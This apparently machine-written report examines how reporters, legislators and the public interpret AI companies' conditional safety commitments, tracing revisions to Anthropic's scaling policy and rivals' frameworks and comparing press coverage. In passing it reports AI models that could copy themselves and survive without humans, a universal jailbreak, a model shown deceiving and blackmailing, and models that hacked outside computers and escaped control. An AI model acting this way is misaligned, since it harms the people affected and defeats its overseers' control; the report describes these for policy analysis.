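# How Journalists, Policymakers and the Public Read AI Companies' Conditional Safety Commitments

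## What is a conditional safety commitment, and what does it say?

A conditional safety commitment is a published statement in which an AI company promises to act in some way if one of its models develops a particular ability. The company may promise a safeguard, such as blocking requests for help with weapons or protecting the model from theft, or it may promise a delay. Companies collect these statements in documents that specialists call frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, that eleven other companies had followed by early 2026 and that the frameworks served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

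These documents are public, but they are long and technical, the companies revise them, and most of the promises in them carry conditions. A reporter, a senator and a Claude subscriber may each form a different idea of what a company has promised.

### The if-then form

Holden Karnofsky described the general idea in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, under the name "if-then commitments". He had helped develop it the year before, and he later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy. In his formula, once a model can do X, the developer must have protections Y ready, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to prepare them.

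His main example is a model that could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. The developer may offer such a model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that coaching. It must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to reach them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

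A conditional safety commitment has four parts. The trigger is the model ability that makes the promise apply; Karnofsky calls it a "tripwire", and most companies call it a capability threshold. The test is how the developer checks whether a model has that ability. The safeguard is the protection the developer has promised to have in place if the model does. The fallback is what the developer does if the safeguard is not ready, usually some form of stopping or waiting.

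The test is the least visible of these to an outsider and probably the hardest to get right. An ideal experiment would give untrained people a model and some basic equipment and see whether they could build and release a real weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Developers instead occasionally do laboratory work with a harmless organism, and far more often ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering these questions is easier than helping an untrained person build a weapon, so a model that does badly on them very likely cannot do the latter. A good score proves much less, because the model may have memorised similar questions. Results also depend on how hard the testers try, since a different prompt or an extra tool can bring out an ability that a first attempt missed. For these reasons, some companies leave a buffer and act when the tests suggest that the model is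 near the threshold.

Karnofsky thought conditional commitments had a political advantage. People who expect dangerous abilities soon and people who never expect them can agree to the same commitment, because it requires little of the second group beyond testing. He meant the form for regulators as well as companies. However, it doesn't specify who judges the test or what happens to a developer that ignores the result, so a company that adopts it voluntarily decides both itself.

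### Anthropic's pause commitment and its exceptions

Anthropic built its first policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. Each level required stricter protection than the one below. ASL-3, for example, required security strong enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model's weights. If its models advanced faster than its protections, the company would pause.

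Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2 (2025), opens by describing the company's September 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" any model that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company had measures in place that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". This sentence covers training as well as release, and it doesn't mention rivals or later amendments. It also lets Anthropic decide what counts as acceptable. Specialists still disagree about how strong the commitment was. Williams and Freund note that Karnofsky has since written of "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Others hold that the company promised more than that phrase suggests.

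Elsewhere in the 2023 document, Anthropic kept the right to loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and where AI would help with the defence. Few readers would expect ordinary commercial competition to count as such an emergency.

In the second version, from October 2024, Anthropic widened this into a competitor clause. It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" it, without equivalent protections. The rival no longer had to be malicious, and the catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. Anthropic said it would then also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. Williams and Freund call this footnote an "escape clause" and conclude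 that it made every commitment in the old policy conditional in principle. On their reading, the pause depended on other developers' models as well as Anthropic's own.

Anthropic also held the right to amend its policy. Under the current text, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose a change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body attached to the company. Anthropic then publishes the new version and logs the differences. It may do so on the day the change takes effect, so the public has no right to advance notice. No one outside the company's governance has to agree to the change.

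Anthropic used that power well before 2026, and by May 2025 it had altered each of the four parts at least once.

- Trigger: in 2023 a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would have called for stronger safeguards automatically. From October 2024 it prompted only further testing and faster preparation.
- Test: the company stretched the interval between full rounds of evaluation from three months to six. In the same update Anthropic disclosed that its latest round had finished three days late under the old rule, and gave rushed testing as the reason for the change.
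- Safeguard: in May 2025 it took sophisticated insiders off the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand. Previously it had left out only those working for a state.
- Fallback: the competitor clause gave it a way to go ahead with weaker protections than its thresholds would otherwise require.

Anthropic logged all of these changes and gave reasons for them. Some of the reasons are good. For example, a rule that forces hurried testing can easily produce worse tests. But a person who had read only the sentence about not training or deploying would have missed most of what determined how strictly it bound Anthropic.

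### What changed in February 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pause commitment and the phrase "public commitment not to train or deploy". Anthropic (2026) introduced the new text as "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems".

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one of them stops to build protections while the others carry on, the company argued, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic granted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund report a further argument, that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had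 crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have required very expensive safeguards or a halt.

Anthropic therefore split its promises into two columns. The first lists what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do. The second lists recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." These recommendations include protecting model weights against theft by states, a standard known as RAND Security Level 4. The unilateral plans are more modest. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, the company will maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections.

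Some delay commitments remain in an appendix, and they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors at that level can make such strong arguments, Anthropic will match their overall standard and will delay until it does. No commitment to delay covers the case described in Anthropic's argument about collective action, where several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless.

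Williams and Freund describe the difference as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals did not match it. It now starts from a lower level and raises it if rivals raise theirs, or if Anthropic is clearly ahead. In theory both arrangements could lead to the same level of protection, but the company now needs a reason to strengthen its protections rather than to weaken them.

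In exchange, the company took on new disclosure duties. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models, including certain models it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify continuing. When the comparison with other developers' risks plays a major part in that reasoning, the board and the Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that are "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one goal of finding ways around the company's own chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. The company set the goal in February 2026 with "moderate confidence" and a target of January 2027, and declared it complete in October. Readers can check whether the company meets such a goal on time,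 but the only consequence of missing this one would have been some embarrassment.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later accepted it. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections, and they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not have carried out. They still expect that dropping the pause commitment will make the release of models with unacceptable risks more likely.

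### The current version, and a threshold that Anthropic has met

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in under five months. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. In April, the company added a clarification that it remains free to pause in any circumstances it thinks appropriate. The clarification did not commit Anthropic to anything, since any developer is free to pause.

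Most of the redrafting concerned one trigger, the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research itself. In version 3.0 Anthropic defined it as a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. That wording could also be taken to mean doubling the productivity of researchers, which is easier to reach, so the company rewrote it in April. In July it revised the threshold again, to make clear that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The alternative route concerns the pace of progress, and has several conditions:

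- Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the baseline rate. The baseline has to cover both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

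To "double" the rate of progress here means to make two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years make 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, rather than the 18-fold gain a casual reader might guess. Anthropic admits in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

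In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. It gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to the private version of the report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not yet". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, concluded from the same evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

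Anthropic said in its stock market listing prospectus on 10 November that it had determined that it met the threshold, Zinner reports, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other a trend. They also show how much the trigger for a commitment can depend on the judgement of the company that made it.

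Under version 3.4, crossing this line triggers security research, closer logging of the company's internal AI work, and systematic tests for models with dangerous tendencies. It also makes outside review of a Risk Report compulsory if the public version leaves out important information. Crossing the line does not by itself stop anything, and the appendix's delay clauses apply at this level of capability only if their conditions about competitors are met. Anthropic did delay the initial training of its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported at the end of November in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

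### Halt clauses at other companies

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each published a clause about stopping. OpenAI's appeared in its Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's in its Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta's in its 2025 Frontier AI Framework. Karnofsky quotes the early wording of the first two in his Carnegie Endowment primer.

| Company | Clause as first published | Date | Status after the revisions of 2025 |
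|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deploy only models that score "medium" risk or below after safeguards; develop further only those that score "high" or below | December 2023 | Replaced in April 2025. "High" capability requires safeguards before deployment, "critical" capability also during development |
| Google DeepMind | If a model reaches a warning level before safeguards are ready, put deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols" | May 2024 | Replaced in February 2025. A hold became one possible part of the response |
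| Meta | Stop development at "critical" risk; do not release at "high" risk | February 2025 | Voluntary, and open to revision by Meta |

Much of a commitment's meaning depends on small words. Google DeepMind's original clause contains an "or", so the company could comply either by stopping or by adding procedures and continuing. The 2024 framework also did not assign particular safeguards to particular thresholds, so the company would decide case by case what was enough. OpenAI's first version was stricter, with a fixed scale of risk levels and an unqualified "only". In April 2025 OpenAI added a competitor clause of its own, under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

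Governments had by then asked the whole industry for something similar. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess the severe risks of their models and to set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also agreed to explain how they would stay below the thresholds, and to publish a framework covering these commitments before the next summit, in France in February 2025. If no safeguard could keep a model's risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it at all.

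That last undertaking is firmer than much of what the companies have since written for themselves, and it contains no competitor clause. But it is voluntary, and each signatory chooses its own thresholds, so a company can comply with the Seoul text by setting a threshold it expects to reach late or never. The legal force of these documents is a separate question.

### Four ways to read a commitment

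People can interpret such a statement in at least four ways, and the differences are clearest when a company changes a threshold.

A reader may take the commitment as a guarantee that the company's AI will be safe. This reader will take a raised threshold to mean that the product has become more dangerous, and will feel deceived if harm occurs, even if the company kept every promise. The texts of the commitments give little support for this reading. Anthropic writes that it "cannot make guarantees" about its protections against weapons misuse when attackers keep adapting.

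Read as a binding pledge, a conditional safety commitment is a promise about the company's conduct that the company may not withdraw on its own. Changing a threshold then looks like a breach, whatever the reasons, unless the people who relied on the promise have agreed to the change. Anthropic invited this reading by using the phrase "public commitment". Williams and Freund think many people understood the pause this way and that the company failed to correct them.

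Anthropic favours the revisable-policy reading, in which the document records present plans and may change for good reasons. It calls the RSP a "living document" and says it always intended it as one. Readers who accept this will expect the company to explain any new threshold and keep a record of the old wording, and they will object to changes that are unannounced, badly argued or suspiciously convenient. This reading describes the amendment rules most accurately. It also suits the company best, because people then debate the reasons for each revision.

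A reader may also suspect that the commitment is marketing, meant to improve the company's reputation while doing little to constrain it. Such a reader expects the company to move a threshold once it becomes expensive to keep. Reputation does play a part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for, and he describes this appeal as a way to push rivals to copy the practice. But a practice can attract recruits and still constrain the company, so his account doesn't settle whether the commitments are just marketing.

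This report uses these four readings to sort the evidence. They are not an established typology, and no survey has shown that people actually think in these categories. They also overlap. A legislator might treat a commitment as a pledge in a hearing and as marketing in private, and different parts of one document can deserve different readings, as the two columns of Anthropic's current policy do.

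This report is about non-expert readers, meaning journalists, policymakers and members of the public who do not specialize in AI safety or AI policy. A senator who votes on AI bills among many others is a non-expert, and so is a business reporter who covers Anthropic's share price, but an official who tests models at a government AI institute is not. Full-time AI reporters are a borderline case, and an important one, because many people know the commitments only through their reporting.

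## How do journalists report these commitments?

Many people probably first heard of Anthropic's pause commitment in the week the company gave it up. TIME reported this first, on 24 February 2026. The magazine interviewed Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and its reporter Billy Perrigo wrote that the company was "dropping the central pledge of its flagship safety policy". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main passages of Perrigo's article in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

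Other newsrooms followed within days, and most also described a company going back on its word. Hardly any mentioned that the commitment already had exceptions. Several repeated TIME's statement that Anthropic had promised to "guarantee" adequate safety in advance, which is stronger than Anthropic's own wording.

### Seven reports compared

The table below covers seven newsrooms other than TIME. Three of the reports come from general or business news outlets: Duffy and Eadicicco's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* for CNN, Purnell's *Anthropic adds caveat to AI safety policy in race against rivals* (2026) for Bloomberg, and Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026) for The Hill. Three more come from technology sites: Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Landymore's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* for Futurism, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls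 Back Safety Protocols*. The seventh is a brief from Semafor. The sample is small and hand-picked, and all seven outlets are American.

| Report | Headline verb | Name for the old rule | Motive given | Right to amend, or competitor clause in the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy and Eadicicco (CNN) | ditches | promise, principle | Competition; Kaplan says safety | A spokesperson says Anthropic always expected to revise the policy |
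| Purnell (Bloomberg) | adds caveat to | policy | Staying competitive | The same spokesperson's statement |
| Shapero (The Hill) | narrows | pledge, commitment | No industry consensus on risk; pausing alone could make the world less safe | Neither |
| Engadget | weakens | pledge | Anthropic's collective action argument; the writer suspects money and the Pentagon | Neither |
| Landymore (Futurism) | drops | pledge, commitment | Rivals and the political climate; the writer is unconvinced | Neither |
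| Gizmodo | rolls back | protocols, promise | Not losing ground to rivals; the writer suspects the Pentagon | Quotes Anthropic's phrase "living document" |
| Semafor | eases | restrictions, pledge | Not slowing down while rivals go ahead | Neither |

Five of the seven (CNN, The Hill, Engadget, Gizmodo and Semafor) mainly used the binding-pledge reading, describing Anthropic as withdrawing from something it had promised. Purnell came closest to the revisable-policy reading, describing a company updating its rules. Landymore leaned towards the marketing reading, calling the commitment a pillar of Anthropic's "safety act" and asking why the company would stop "even pretending to lead by example". Nobody relied mainly on the guarantee reading, although some of the wording was close to it.

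These assignments take some judgement. Engadget, for example, also called the pledge a big part of Anthropic's pitch to customers, and Gizmodo called it a way for the company to stand out from its competitors. Seven reports can show that a reading occurs, but not how common it is. A proper content analysis would start from every article in a news database, set the sorting rules in advance and have at least two people apply them separately.

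The last column of the table matters most for judging what Anthropic did. None of the seven reporters mentioned the competitor clause Anthropic had added in October 2024. Purnell's headline is the mildest of the group, but a reader could easily conclude from "adds caveat" that there had been no caveat before.

Three of the reports said that the policy was always going to change, but only by quoting Anthropic. A sceptical reader has little reason to believe a spokesperson who says this on the day of an unpopular change. Reporters could have confirmed it from the 2023 policy, which set out a formal process for updates. The same policy said that Anthropic expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a new safety level or adjusting a set of tests. Removing the pause was hardly incremental, so a fuller account of the amendment rules would have supported Anthropic only in part.

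Purnell was the only one of the seven to explain that Anthropic would still delay dangerous development when it believed it had a significant lead. Duffy and Eadicicco described the whole new framework as "nonbinding". Anthropic had used that word only for the public goals on which it would grade itself, and Shapero reported it that way.

Reporters had to choose between two accounts of Anthropic's motive. Anthropic publicly justified the change on safety grounds, arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Purnell opened by reporting that the company found the change "necessary to remain competitive", and Duffy and Eadicicco wrote that the old policy could have hindered Anthropic in a growing market. The two motives are different even though both would lead to the same action, and reporters have no duty to accept the more flattering one. Landymore quoted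 the safety argument and allowed that it might hold "a kernel of truth", but still called it a "spurious justification".

### How "implemented" became "guarantee"

TIME reported that Anthropic had committed in 2023 "to never train an AI system unless it could guarantee in advance" that its safety measures were adequate. Six of the seven newsrooms in the table credited TIME or quoted its interview with Kaplan, and variants of this sentence appeared in several places. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, a trade press report, repeated it almost word for word. Tech Newsday, another small outlet, went further in *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026).

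The table below compares the condition that Anthropic set for itself with the condition that readers of each report would have taken away.

| Source | What Anthropic needed before it could go ahead |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | The ability to "comply with the safety procedures" for the model's level |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | To have "implemented" measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels" |
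| TIME, as quoted by Mowshowitz | To "guarantee in advance" that its measures were adequate |
| Engadget | Safety guidelines that "can be guaranteed in advance" |
| Tech Newsday | An "ability to guarantee safety" |
| Semafor | To be "certain that AI would be safe" |

Neither of Anthropic's sentences contains the word "guarantee". A form of the word occurs once in the main body of the 2023 policy, from the general framework to the rules for testing, in a passage unrelated to the pause. There, Anthropic considers relaxing its rules on storing customers' data "where safety can be guaranteed".

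Replacing "implement" with "guarantee" changes what the company has to show. An outsider with enough access could check whether Anthropic had implemented a measure, such as a filter that blocks questions about weapons. But Anthropic could guarantee that the measure is adequate only if it knew how every future attacker would behave.

In May 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards switched on. Kaplan told Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, that he did not want to claim the system was "perfect in any way". Anthropic's bounty programme had already found one universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats all of a model's safeguards at once, and the company had patched it. Anthropic could satisfy the wording of its policy by having the required safeguards in place. If the policy had demanded a guarantee, Kaplan's remark would have come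 close to admitting a breach.

TIME's sentence was also too broad, because Anthropic never promised to hold back every AI system until it had proved its safeguards. Under the 2023 policy, it could keep training below the danger threshold, and it planned to get quite close to that threshold. Anthropic would test a model each time the model's effective compute grew fourfold. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvements in technique.) The tests were meant to trigger early, leaving a sixfold margin before the real threshold. If a model triggered one and the next level's protections were not ready, Anthropic would pause and investigate. If it found the test had been too cautious, it could write a new one, amend the policy and resume training.

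In other respects TIME was fair. "In advance" is accurate, because Anthropic promised to have its ASL-3 security in place before training an ASL-3 model. Some of the company's other language was very strong. It promised not to deploy such a model until thorough testing by experts "finds no risk of catastrophe", and it said it expected the main ASL-3 commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints". Tech Newsday wrote of a "binding commitment", and Anthropic's own document uses the same adjective, though the company may only have meant that the constraints would be hard to meet.

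Perrigo also described the old rules more precisely in the same article, writing that they had barred Anthropic from training models "above a certain level" if appropriate measures "weren't already in place". That description is about right on both scope and standard, but the outlets that borrowed from TIME used the version with the guarantee.

Specialists don't always paraphrase more carefully. Williams and Freund kept the condition, writing that under the old policy Anthropic would pause if it couldn't implement adequate protections before reaching the next level. But the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the old rule as a commitment "to never release catastrophically harmful AI". That is stronger than TIME's version because it describes an outcome and doesn't mention safeguards.

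A second paraphrase in the same coverage changed the meaning of a criticism. Chris Painter, a director at the evaluator METR, had told TIME that he was concerned about losing clear thresholds. TIME wrote that without them there might be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off alarms. Engadget explained the phrase as a series of rationalisations that could lead the company down a "very dark path", which turned a concern about unnoticed danger into a warning about the company's character.

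### The Pentagon dispute

On the day Anthropic published its revision, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and gave him until Friday to loosen the restrictions on military use of Claude or risk losing a $200 million contract. Hegseth also threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk, which would force other Pentagon contractors to certify that they did not use Claude in their Pentagon work. As an alternative, he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private companies in the name of national defence.

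The two stories concerned different documents. The Responsible Scaling Policy covers what Anthropic itself will do when its models become dangerous. Anthropic's usage policy restricts what customers may do with Claude. The Pentagon objected to the usage policy, particularly its limits on mass domestic surveillance and on weapons that operate without human involvement. Shapero stated that the usage policy was "at issue". Other reporters used the same few words for both documents. Duffy and Eadicicco, for example, wrote that Anthropic had given up "self-imposed guardrails" and that Hegseth wanted it to "roll back the company's AI safeguards". A hurried reader could conclude that Anthropic had met Hegseth's demand the same day he made it.

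CNN's account changed within hours or days. In an early version, which the Canadian news channel CP24 republished, the reporters wrote that it was "not clear" whether the revision was related to the meeting. In the updated version, they cited an unnamed source who called the two matters "separate and unrelated". The headline on that version still placed the change "in the middle of an AI red line fight with the Pentagon". The timing is accurate, but someone who saw only the headline would probably assume a connection that the article's source denied.

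Five of the seven reports in the first table mention the Pentagon, and CNN, Engadget and Gizmodo do so in their headlines. Purnell and Semafor don't mention it. Engadget called the Pentagon's pressure campaign "the elephant in the room". Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had told The Wall Street Journal the revision had nothing to do with the negotiations. Gizmodo thought it possible, "maybe even likely", that the company was always going to loosen its rules but, given the pressure, still found it "hard not to read the change in that light".

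The evidence against a causal link is fairly good. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that staff could join discussions of something like the new policy as early as January 2025, and that drafts close to the final text had circulated for at least three months. Landymore dates the Pentagon contract to the summer of 2025. If both are right, Anthropic was considering this kind of revision before it had the contract that Hegseth was threatening to cancel. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told CNN that the shift reflected the company's confidence in its product and not military pressure, according to the summary in SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*.

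This evidence does not show why Anthropic published on that particular Tuesday. Mowshowitz reports that the board had approved the changes only "very recently", so the dispute could have affected the timing without affecting the content. But Anthropic did not give in on the usage policy. Duffy and Eadicicco reported that it was unwilling to drop its two restrictions, and the Center for AI Safety later described the company fighting in court against its designation as a supply chain risk.

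### Did reporters mention the conditions earlier?

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its newly published policy. Journalists who centred their February 2026 stories on the pause were emphasising the same commitment that Anthropic had.

When Anthropic introduced its first ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it appeared to be keeping a commitment. Perrigo covered the safeguards for TIME, nine months before he wrote about the guarantee. He wrote that the Responsible Scaling Policy and others like it were voluntary, and that companies could change or abandon them "at will". Anthropic alone judged whether it was complying, he wrote, and breaking the policy carried no outside penalty except possible damage to its reputation. He added that Anthropic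 had kept to the policy so far.

TIME's readers therefore had a good account of the policy's weaknesses before Anthropic revised it. Perrigo also explained why Anthropic thought the policy would work anyway. If the company failed to build its safeguards in time, it would have to hold back new models and might lose customers, so it had a commercial reason to prepare. That incentive depended on Anthropic's willingness to hold a model back, which it later gave up.

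Others covered the same launch as news about a dangerous product. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that Anthropic had classified Claude Opus 4 as Level 3 on a "four-point scale", meaning that it posed "significantly higher risk". This makes the level sound like a measurement of the model, but in Anthropic's policy the levels are mainly sets of safeguards, although the company admits to using the terms loosely for models too. Kaplan had told Perrigo that Anthropic did not know whether the model had reached the relevant threshold. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule that out, and it might relax them after more testing. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) focused more on the protections, describing tighter controls against theft and misuse.

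OpenAI's revision of April 2025 produced a different kind of story, because there the exception was the news. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company attached four conditions to its new competitor clause. To adjust its requirements, it would have to:

- confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
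- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", by which it presumably meant more protective than the rival's.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) puts the exception in its headline and quotes all four conditions in full, so readers can see both the loophole and the limits OpenAI placed on it. The article also presents the change alongside reports that the company was giving its testers less time.

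In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) gave Fortune's readers less detail, quoting the sentence about adjusting requirements but none of the conditions. They also wrote that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. That may follow from the clause, but OpenAI's announcement mentions only a rival's "high-risk" system and an adjustment to OpenAI's own requirements.

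Goldman and Kahn then compared the new rule with the old one, under which OpenAI would release nothing above "medium" risk. The two rules are hard to compare because OpenAI had changed what it was measuring. The old "medium" was the risk that remained after safeguards, while the new "high" refers to what a model can do before OpenAI adds the safeguards it requires for release. A model rated "high" on the new scale could in principle have passed under the old rule. Someone who saw only the two labels would think that OpenAI had simply raised the amount of risk it would accept.

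Fortune gathered a wide range of outside opinion, which the February reports on Anthropic mostly lacked. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose), but he was happy overall to see the framework updated. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it useful that companies shared their reasoning, but worried that they were dropping risks from their frameworks just as their models came close to posing them. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the sentence about rivals as a sign that nothing the company said about safety was "carved in stone". He saw the right to amend as a reason to distrust everything else in the document.

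These articles suggest that reporters mention an exception when a company announces it but tend to omit it later. TechCrunch centered a story on OpenAI's competitor clause within a day of its announcement. Anthropic's similar clause was sixteen months old by February 2026, and none of the seven reporters in the table mentioned it. A handful of articles can't establish the pattern, but a plausible explanation is that reporters on deadline compare the new document with the company's summary of the old one. Anthropic's summary included a commitment not to train or deploy, with the exceptions much further down.

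### Was the coverage wrong?

Mowshowitz found in April 2026 that almost all mainstream coverage presented the revision as Anthropic abandoning or walking back its core safety promises. He took a Wall Street Journal headline, "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments", as typical. In his view this "oversimplifies the situation, leaving a lot out, but doesn't seem wrong".

Mowshowitz knew about the exceptions that the reporters missed. He quotes the competitor clause in full and acknowledges that Anthropic had "technically" reserved the right to do what it did. But he thinks the clause was written for something like an emergency, in which a rival had already crossed a dangerous threshold and Anthropic would add little to the risk. As he understands the new policy, Anthropic is prepared to reach such a threshold first. If he is right, mentioning the old clause would have made the articles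 more accurate without changing their main point. Mowshowitz criticizes the revision and believes Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, so he is not a neutral judge of reporters who agreed with him.

Some shorter accounts got the facts wrong. *Anthropic, Facing Competition, Scales Back Safety Commitment*, a one-paragraph news summary from giga.law, reported that Anthropic "previously paused development work" on models that could be dangerous and would now end "that practice". Anthropic had promised to pause under certain conditions, but the summary's readers would think the company had given up something it regularly did.

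Thomas, the Anthropic employee, expected people to argue publicly about the broken commitment and pay too little attention to whether the new policy was any good. The seven news reports partly support him. CNN, Engadget and Gizmodo mentioned the new public reports on risk, but only Engadget included an outside specialist's opinion of the revised policy, and it took Painter's comments from TIME. None of the seven examined whether the public would learn anything from the risk reports that it had not learned from the old thresholds.

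Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, gave another reason to think that journalists who mourned the pause pledge had overvalued it. She told a reporter that Anthropic's policy had always focused on future catastrophes at the expense of addressing harm its chatbot could already do, and that the company was now dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

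Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to use its competitors' behaviour as an excuse for going ahead in nearly every case. He promised to admit his mistake publicly if the company ever paused for an extended period in a way that significantly hurt the company. His prediction became more relevant in November, when Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models.

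## How do policymakers read and use them?

Legislators quote these commitments back to the companies as evidence of broken promises, while governments sponsor new ones and present them to voters as an achievement. Both tend to use strong language, but it is harder to tell whether they consider the commitments binding.

### Sanders's letter to three chief executives

On 10 August 2026, Bernie Sanders (2026), an independent US senator from Vermont, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and told them to pause AI development. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its models had hacked into another company's computers, and Anthropic and Meta then reported that they had also lost control of models. Researchers had also just used AI to create new viruses. *Bernie Sanders Urges OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Pause Advanced AI Development*, a report from TechRepublic (2026), explains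 that these viruses infect bacteria and were designed in controlled research. Sanders feared that the same methods could lead to weapons that kill tens of millions of people. He wrote that carrying on regardless was "a betrayal of your own stated commitments".

He then quoted one promise from each company. The table compares the condition attached to each promise with what the public knew on the day he wrote.

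| Company and year | Promise Sanders quoted | Condition | Evidence on 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Anthropic's ability to scale up its models outstrips its ability to follow its safety procedures | Sanders named no procedure that Anthropic had failed to follow, and Anthropic had dropped the promise in February |
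| Meta, 2025 | "we will stop development" | A model "is assessed" as reaching the critical risk threshold, and nobody can mitigate the risk | Sanders cited no such assessment |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "halt further development" | A model reaches "critical" capability and strong safeguards are not in place | OpenAI had said three days earlier that it could not rule out "critical" capability in its next model, Astra |

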